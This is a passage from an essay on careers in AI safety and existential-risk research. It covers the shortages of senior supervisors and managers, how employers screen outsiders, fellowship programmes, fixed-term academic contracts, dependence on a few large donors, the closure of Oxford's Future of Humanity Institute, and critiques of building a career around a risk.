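Suppose a research group has ten senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, so it employs 20 juniors. A donor offers to pay for ten more juniors, but the group first has to hire five more seniors to supervise them. If it can't, it has five vacancies and no new junior jobs to offer. Hundreds of trained beginners could apply that year, and the five senior posts would still be vacant.

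Rapid growth makes the shortage worse. A field that grows by 21% a year was 1 ÷ 1.21⁵ = 39% of its present size five years ago, so at most 39% of its staff can have five years' experience in it. At 50% growth, the limit is 13%. The share is lower still if any of the people who worked in the field five years ago have left. Employers can only fill the gap by hiring people who gained their experience in other fields.

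Each organisation also has a reason to leave the training to others. A group that hires no beginners saves its senior staff time this year, and can hope that in three years it will recruit someone another group has trained. If every group does this, no group will have trained anyone for the others to recruit.

### What AI tools do to junior jobs

AI tools may make first jobs even scarcer. Some teams at frontier companies told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build whole features of a program. Experienced engineers notice and correct an agent's badly designed code, but beginners are more likely to accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

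Employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations thought people who can start new lines of research would become more valuable within two years. For now, they still mainly wanted researchers who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda.

People who were seeing their own work change made these forecasts a year ago. MATS had published a similar report in 2024, and Teichman said he hadn't formally checked how well it held up but thought it got the direction right.

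Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants (roughly the top tenth at SPAR) would need one to three years to start contributing. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because these participants feel more urgency about changing careers. Kairos gives the shorter estimate as a reason to expand its work with young people, so it has an interest in that figure. But both accounts could be accurate if AI tools make the best beginners more useful and reduce the need for average ones.

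### Programmes for researchers, vacancies for managers

About 20 fellowships train researchers, and in 2026 they will produce seven or eight times as many fellows as the roughly seven fellowships for other work, which will produce around 300. By comparison, of the 3,654 AI safety jobs that 80,000 Hours listed between March 2023 and March 2026, 43% called for research skills and 19% for operations, a ratio of a little over two to one. One advert can ask for both, and many jobs are never listed there, but training seems to lean towards research much more than hiring does.

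A research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. A post in operations or programme management may attract hundreds, but only zero to five of them have the commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general ability that the employer wants. Żurek says organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but have more trouble filling jobs like running a fellowship, which involve judging which people and projects matter.

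Heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce. Employers usually have to choose between junior candidates who care about the mission and experienced ones who don't. One such vacancy can delay several other hires, because a research group may have the money for four scientists but nobody to recruit them or manage their contracts.

The shortage is uneven. The head of one small research organisation said it had solved its operations problem by hiring someone on a recommendation. Employers who find staff this way have no reason to advertise, so these hires don't help applicants without contacts.

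Research managers are also hard to find. They help researchers plan and finish projects and work with other people. Żurek points out that they don't have to be great researchers themselves. Hana has coordinated engineers and contractors on flood defences, which is fairly similar work, but an employer might still prefer a former MATS fellow who has never managed anyone.

There is a reasonable argument for that preference. One experienced manager in the field said they could teach a researcher to manage people, but couldn't teach someone with only a business degree enough to set technical priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective-altruism organisation, and all the students dropped out.

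But promoting researchers also causes problems. Some researchers have taken over management out of duty and had to learn the job as they went. Elsewhere, people without an operations background ran operations so badly that others had to correct their work. Hana's engineering degree may put her in a better position than either group, if an employer notices it.

### Signals that outsiders can't read

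In 2026, two people who were themselves trying to move into AI safety interviewed 25 others about hiring. Eighteen were experienced professionals seriously trying to join the field, and seven led organisations or matched people to jobs. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in areas such as law, government, technology and health care. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs to try to make the move.

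Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the candidate had attended and whether the candidate knew its vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside, and nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. An employer asked one recruiter to screen people for "taste" and a distinctive online presence without defining either. Seven candidates could no longer justify putting more effort into their job search.

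Time pressure explains part of this. Reviewers spend between 30 seconds and five minutes on each application, so 670 applications take between six and 56 hours. A reviewer recognises the name of a well-known fellowship at once, but would need a minute or two to judge Hana on three years of flood-defence projects. Choosing by familiar names will usually find somebody acceptable, but it will also reject people because the reviewer doesn't know the places they have worked.

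The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the interviewers' earlier article about barriers to entry, so people with a bad experience were more likely to take part. The analysis also didn't separate those who had already found a job from those still looking.

Employers and career changers disagree most about how long an outsider needs to learn the field. Several people in the first round of interviews (eight conversations and written replies) thought an experienced professional could learn enough in weeks. One organisation had hired someone with no background in AI safety to deal with outside institutions, who soon made the organisation much more efficient. Żurek thinks field-building is different, because it depends on a wide network and on knowledge that a reading group can't provide.

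Replying to a comment on the review, Żurek said that people with field-building experience exist outside AI safety but are very difficult to find. Another reader disagreed, noting that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and suggested that AI safety organisations were looking in the wrong places. They disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. A newcomer could run a conference well after a month, but would probably need longer to judge which of 50 research proposals deserved a place on the programme.

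### When it pays to wait for a better candidate

Employers have good reasons to be careful about hiring. In a team of five, one bad hire is a fifth of the staff, and senior staff, who are already short of time, have to deal with the consequences. CVs are also becoming less reliable. Recruiters have met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs, and one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials.

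But an empty post costs something every month. Suppose a good hire does one unit of useful work a month and the employer is planning for the next 24 months. Today's best candidate has a 70% chance of working out. If they don't, they contribute nothing, cost their colleagues c units of work, and leave the post empty. Hiring them now is worth

0.7 × 24 − 0.3c = 16.8 − 0.3c.

If six more months of searching would produce someone with a 90% chance, waiting is worth

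0.9 × 18 − 0.1c = 16.2 − 0.1c.

Waiting is better if c is more than 3, meaning that a bad hire would make colleagues lose more than three months of good work. That is plausible for a research director but less so for an events assistant.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the employer learns from it. If the longer search raises the chance of a good hire only to 75%, waiting is worth 13.5 − 0.25c, and a bad hire would have to lose the employer 66 months of work to justify it. Employers may not learn much from extra tests, since MATS's application process predicted mentors' ratings poorly.

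Some searches look hard to defend on this basis. One candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests. An interviewee from the technology industry described a simpler rule of making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. Another professional said that regulated financial firms accept bad hires as a normal part of business. Those firms manage performance closely after hiring, and a small nonprofit where dismissals are painful would have to learn to do the same to take this approach.

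Long searches take up applicants' time as well. One applicant reported spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). The general form took four hours, applications to particular mentors 13, a coding test two and a work test three. If each of the 2,200 people who applied for the summer 2026 cohort spent four hours on the general form, the form alone took 8,800 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Some of this effort isn't wasted, since applicants can reuse their answers elsewhere.

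Employers haven't agreed on a better test. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people but produce less research. Short trials would also be difficult for anyone who has a job or children, or who needs a visa.

### Remedies and results so far

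Training research managers deals most directly with the shortage of supervisors. In the earlier example, a group had ten seniors and 20 juniors. If five managers took over enough planning and coaching for each senior to supervise three juniors, the group could employ 30 juniors, ten more than before. This assumes that the managers are good and that the group can pay for all 15 new people.

Little of this training exists yet. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a pilot series of workshops for managers in the field, who often get no training when they take on staff. The workshops' organiser interviewed more than ten managers before writing the curriculum. GovAI's job advert *Talent Program Manager* seeks someone to design routes into the field for experienced people, including research managers and operations leads, and to test whether each route works better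 than the alternatives. Neither project has published results.

The workshops came out of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley that Kairos runs with Constellation, an AI safety research centre. The first 27 residents finished in late August. They received $6,000 a month and housing, and worked on practical projects, in some cases as chief of staff to a senior person. An employer can learn more about a candidate from a summer of this work than from an application form.

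Kairos and Constellation hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months, so they can't know whether they have succeeded until August 2027. Several residents spent the summer building programmes to bring more people into AI safety. These programmes will be useful if they reach experienced managers, as one three-day workshop in September tried to do, but if they mostly attract more students, they will increase competition for junior research jobs.

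Others are copying the idea. MATS opened a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. People who had struggled to enter the field set up Gen Stream, a small London programme for early-career generalists. Its organisers warn applicants that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply.

Kairos has better evidence for its older programmes. It has found around 80 former participants in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, using an AI agent to search for them and staff to check each one by hand. The success rate can't be calculated without the total number of participants, and Kairos can't be sure how many of the 80 would have found such a job anyway.

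Shared lists of candidates are meant to help employers find people whom others have already assessed, but using them is currently slow. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (2026) describes how a recruiter asks another organisation for its list, waits for a spreadsheet, searches it by hand and copies out the promising names. Those people then fill in a new form with many of the same questions. Kairos is testing a database called Talent Commons with MATS and Constellation. Candidates must opt in, and can see their profile, add to it or leave at any time.

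A shared list of candidates would save time and might help people who narrowly miss out on a job, but it could also spread mistakes. Suppose five employers each have a 40% chance of recognising a good candidate. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. If they all rely on the same rating, it is 40%. Talent Commons will be safer if employers use it to find people and look at their work than if they use it to look up a score.

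Better rejection letters would be cheaper. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares letters from more than 20 programmes. Nearly all encourage people to apply again, and almost half recommend BlueDot, which runs introductory courses. Recommending BlueDot is good advice for beginners but infuriating for applicants who have already taken all its courses. The training programme ML4Good has seven versions of its letter, so it can tell one person that they just missed a place and another that they are overqualified and should apply to teach.

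Telling applicants who were nearly selected how close they came takes little effort and might stop some of them giving up. Detailed comments take longer and, in some countries, can expose an employer to legal claims. Reviewers could write them only for applicants who reach the later stages. Nobody has yet measured whether applicants who get a more informative rejection letter are more likely to stay in the field or to succeed next time. A programme could find out within a year by randomly choosing which of two versions of the letter each rejected applicant receives.

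None of these remedies creates many jobs directly. Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field should start more organisations, and that there are enough promising lines of research to occupy new staff. He notes that frontier AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year while people in AI safety worried that growth would dilute the quality of their field. A founder who hires three people creates four jobs, but a new organisation needs experienced staff as much as an old one does, and it needs funding to pay them.

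## Paying for lasting posts

Donors usually give money for a few years at a time, but a founder who hires staff still has to pay them after a grant ends. Someone can therefore spend a decade in existential-risk work without ever being sure of having a job in three years.

### What keeps someone in the field

Suppose Hana finishes a doctorate and joins CSER as a research associate on £40,000, paid from a three-year grant. To stay, she needs new funding when the grant ends, and eventually she will want a promotion. At CSER's 2026 rates, a research associate earns at most £46,049 and an assistant professor at least £47,389. The difference is small, but she can move up only if a post opens, and she would have to compete with outsiders for it.

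She is also safer if other employers want her, and her engineering degree helps with that. Someone who has only run fellowships has fewer options. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* warns that this work builds fairly weak career capital (skills and credentials that employers value) outside AI safety, and that people move from research or policy into field-building more easily than they move back. That may put off some of the experienced managers the field is short of.

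### How grants pay for a centre

Suppose a research centre has ten staff who each cost £65,000 a year, including pensions and employer's tax. A donor pays for five of them until 2028, a research council pays for three until 2029, and a charity pays for two until 2030. In 2027 the director has to start looking for money to replace the donor's grant. If every application fails, the five people it pays for leave in 2028, even if they do the centre's best work.

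Having several funders spreads the risk, but each may want something different. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute got about a fifth of its money before 2016 from the reinsurer Amlin, and in return studied how insurers' shared models could cause a wider failure. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit for the institute. He concludes that long-term money with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum.

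Short contracts also have advantages for the employer. Sandberg explains that Oxford found it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so contracts of two or three years let the institute take a chance on unusual people. He guesses that about 30% were offered an extension. At that rate, perhaps one in ten new researchers would be offered a third contract. Sandberg thinks short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists, but they probably also favoured people who were in a position to accept the uncertainty.

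### Cambridge's contracts

CSER still hires people for fixed terms, even though it has its own degree. The two assistant professors who were to lead the MPhil had funding for four years "in the first instance", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)* (2024). That wording allows an extension but doesn't promise one. The next assistant professor, due to start by September 2026, had funding for only three years, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025).

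The university offered three more fixed-term jobs in 2026: *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)*, *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* and *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*. "Unestablished" is Cambridge's term for a post outside its list of formal university offices. EvEx is a publicly funded programme that helps civil servants and the public use research. University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026) gives the end date of the EvEx contract.

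| Post at CSER | Advertised | Salary | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assistant professors to lead the MPhil | September 2024 | £45,585 to £57,696 | 4 years |
| Assistant professor | December 2025 | £47,389 to £59,966 | 3 years |
| Research assistant or associate, EvEx | April 2026 | £31,236 to £46,049 | Until 31 July 2029 |
| Research associate, environmental risks | June 2026 | £37,694 to £46,049 | Fixed term |
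| Teaching associate for the MPhil | July 2026 | £35,608 to £46,049 | 3 years |

An assistant professor who started in September 2026 has funding only until about September 2029, so if Hana starts a PhD with them in October 2027, she could lose her supervisor partway through. Before accepting a place, she should ask who would supervise her if that happened.

Under British law, someone who has worked on successive fixed-term contracts for four years normally becomes a permanent employee, unless the employer can justify another fixed term. But an employer can still make permanent staff redundant when a grant ends.

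### What students can pay for

Tuition can provide some of that money. Suppose 30 students pay an average of £30,000 a year, or £900,000 in total, and the university keeps half for buildings, libraries and administration. The other £450,000 would pay for almost seven assistant professors at £65,000 each. If only 15 students enrolled, half of their tuition would pay for three.

A teaching duty also gives the university a reason to keep a post. The university can let a researcher go when a project ends, but it has to teach the students it has admitted, so it must replace a lecturer who leaves. In the MPhil's first year, the University of Cambridge looked for a temporary teaching associate to work alongside the existing one.

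But teaching leaves staff less time for research. Ten hours of supervision for each of 30 students comes to 300 hours a year, not counting lecture preparation and marking. The income also depends on recruiting a new class every year, and a change in visa rules could cut it quickly if most of the students come from abroad.

So far CSER has to teach the course without permanent posts for it. The university may be waiting to see whether students keep applying, which would be reasonable with such a new course. If students do keep applying, the university could make the course leaders permanent and use grants for temporary work.

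### How Oxford's institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute did not have to teach, and by its last decade it had plenty of money. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. Its Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two-year posts, and it also paid for doctoral students from most parts of the university.

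The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The institute could no longer recruit research scholars or replace staff who left. Its largest team, AI governance, became an independent organisation, GovAI, in 2021. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that one researcher learned of the decision from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

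Oxford has said little about its reasons. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The university had suspended and investigated him in 2023 over a racist email he wrote in 1996, but it accepted his apology as sincere and let him return to work. He says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

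Former staff blame bureaucracy. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In a comment reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, he compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where colourful fish can live, and says the institute outgrew its hole.

Some of them also blame the institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the scholars programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Another former member, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. Sandberg accepts that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

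These accounts are compatible. The faculty had to administer an institute that had grown larger than the faculty, employed mostly non-philosophers and did not have to teach the faculty's students. More grant money meant more administration for people who saw little benefit from it. CSER's teaching gives its university a stronger reason to accept the administrative work, provided that the centre also stays on good terms with the people who do it.

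Most of the people did well. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the first ten scholars to leave. Three took or kept jobs at the institute, one became a postdoctoral fellow elsewhere in Oxford, and one joined a research centre in Washington. Two went on to further degrees, and one received $200,000 to run a new research organisation. Among the senior staff, Toby Ord moved to Oxford's Martin School, Sandberg joined a new centre for long-term futures research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI company. But later applicants lost a way into the field.

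The Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, was closer to ordinary academic philosophy and economics, but it closed too, at the end of July 2025. Its *History of GPI* gives no reason. Open Philanthropy had given it £2,065,000 for running costs in 2023 and later added £2,395,000. The institute's predoctoral programme in economics placed people at universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics. Those who earn an economics doctorate there will still have a credential that other employers recognise.

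Donors could pay for lasting posts with an endowment, which is money that an institution invests, spending only the returns. If an institution spends 4% a year, a £13.3 million endowment provides £532,000, enough for about eight people at £65,000 each. But a donor who expects AI to transform the world within ten years won't want to pay for salaries in 2060. An endowment also wouldn't have protected the Oxford institute from a hiring freeze.

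### One very large donor

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, puts Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy at "likely way over 50%". Figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from the charity-funding platform Manifund, support this estimate.

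| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |

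Coefficient's share of these totals falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. Both figures are rough because some money passes through two funders and Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. If $700 million of it went to AI safety, the 2026 share would be 45%.

The field depends more on a few people than the number of funding organisations suggests. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A charity with grants from both funders may therefore depend on one person's money.

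This affects how safe Hana is if she changes jobs. Suppose she could work for either of two charities, and each has a 10% chance of losing its donor next year. The chance that both lose their funding is 1% if they have separate donors who decide independently, but 10% if they share a donor. Żurek also points out that Coefficient won't fund some whole groups of projects because of constraints on its own position. People working on those projects need another donor, however good their work is.

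### When a large funder leaves

Nuclear security has already lost a funder of similar importance. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, announced that it would stop funding nuclear policy work, which it had supported for several decades. It had provided roughly half of the field's private money. Estimates put private funding at a little under $50 million a year before the exit and a little over $30 million afterwards. If each post costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, a drop of $15 million is equivalent to about 100 jobs.

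Other donors would have had to double their giving to replace MacArthur, and they didn't. Longview now runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy, but the European Leadership Network still describes a shrinking field. If Coefficient had left AI safety in 2025, the other funders in the table would have had to give 3.6 times as much to replace it. On the 2026 figures they would have to give 2.2 times as much, close to the doubling that nuclear policy needed.

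Nuclear specialists can at least look for work in defence ministries, national laboratories and international inspectorates. A machine-learning researcher can join a company, though perhaps not to work on safety. People with broad training in existential risk have fewer obvious alternatives.

Existential-risk work has also lost a donor much more suddenly. Ough describes staff from the Oxford institute travelling to the Bahamas in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away large sums. His business collapsed that autumn after a fraud that cost millions of people money. Unlike MacArthur's grantees, people who had counted on his money had no time to plan.

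### Money from AI shareholders

Much of the new money will come from people and institutions that own parts of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of the grants or opened applications. Coefficient Giving's chief executive also expected the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

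Anthropic's shareholders could add much more. The company filed to go public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If shareholders set aside $10 billion, gave away 5% of it a year and directed a quarter of that to AI safety, the field would receive $125 million a year, about twice the Survival and Flourishing Fund's expected total for 2026.

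That would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient, but not necessarily make jobs safer. If AI companies' share prices halved, many of these donors would become poorer at the same time. A charity with five donors who all hold Anthropic shares is less protected than it seems. It would be safer if it asked for several years of funding at once and kept a year's salaries in reserve.

The source of the money could also compromise research. An analyst whose salary comes from Anthropic's shareholders may hesitate to recommend a rule that would lower the share price. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. According to Manifund, Coefficient normally donates its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it doesn't profit from the policies it funds. But a strict funder may have to turn down a very large gift.

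People who work on other risks may get little of this money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The fund recommended $34 million in total, so biosecurity's share was about $2.4 million. Someone who studies volcanoes may do better applying to a research council or a university that needs a lecturer.

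### Whether a salary gives people a reason to exaggerate

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, Alexey Guzey objects to any lasting career in this field. He argues that people who build a career on a risk have a reason to keep it prominent, because they would lose their job and standing if it went away. He cites the writer Patrick MacKenzie's remark that you should give someone a problem as a project if you want it solved, and as a job if you don't. Guzey imagines a government department that every year reports progress, finds the problem more urgent than ever and asks for more staff.

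Guzey also thinks that talented people waste years on frightening thought experiments when they could be curing diseases, and that drawing attention to a danger can make it worse. He cites Sam Altman's view that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, probably did more than anyone to speed it up by getting people interested in it. Guzey says that Bostrom, who kept other interests, now considers the risks overblown. But Bostrom told Ough in 2024 that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking.

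Guzey makes an exception for a giant asteroid due to hit Earth in ten years, because people would deal with it and move on. But finding the asteroid first means paying astronomers to search for decades without knowing whether one is coming. NASA's surveys have found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in the next century. The astronomers reported this even though their careers depended on the danger. They then began looking for smaller asteroids. Guzey could count that in his favour, but a smaller asteroid could still destroy a city.

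Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, either. Dentists earn more when people have bad teeth, but they are still right that sugar causes decay. AI company employees who own shares have a much larger financial reason to play down the risks than most charity researchers have to exaggerate them. Warning about risks to society can also damage people's reputations. The Global Priorities Institute lists a 2025 paper on this by its own staff and others.

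The same institute employed one of the field's sharper critics, the philosopher David Thorstad. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, he questions whether reducing existential risk is as valuable as its supporters claim. In his simplest model, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance r of extinction is the same in each. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Suppose people cut this century's risk to zero and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The value rises to v/r, a gain of

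v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v.

So removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, however large r is. Defenders of the field can reply that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, which would make surviving this century worth far more. Thorstad published the argument while working at an institute that took millions of pounds from the field's largest donor, so the donor's funding does not secure everyone's agreement.

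A philosopher like Thorstad can find work in an ordinary department. Guzey's objection applies more strongly to someone whose only likely employer is a charity that has one donor and works on one risk. A permanent lecturer in global risk has less to lose, because she could decide that human extinction from AI is very unlikely and keep teaching about floods and pandemics. She would still have some reason to make her subject sound exciting, since the course needs students every year.

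Other fields have ways of limiting this problem. In the United States, one agency investigates air crashes and another regulates airlines, so the investigators don't have to judge their own rules. Texas abolishes most state agencies after a set period, usually 12 years, unless the legislature votes to keep them. Medical journals ask researchers to declare who pays them, which lets readers allow for a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

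A donor could combine these ideas. Suppose it funds ten people for six years to find out whether a volcanic winter could cause a worldwide famine. In the fifth year, three reviewers with no income from the field read the results and decide whether the work should continue. The donor promises at the start that if the reviewers recommend stopping, it will pay the team for another year while they look for other jobs. At £65,000 each, the extra year would cost £650,000. The team would then have much less to lose by reporting that the danger is small.
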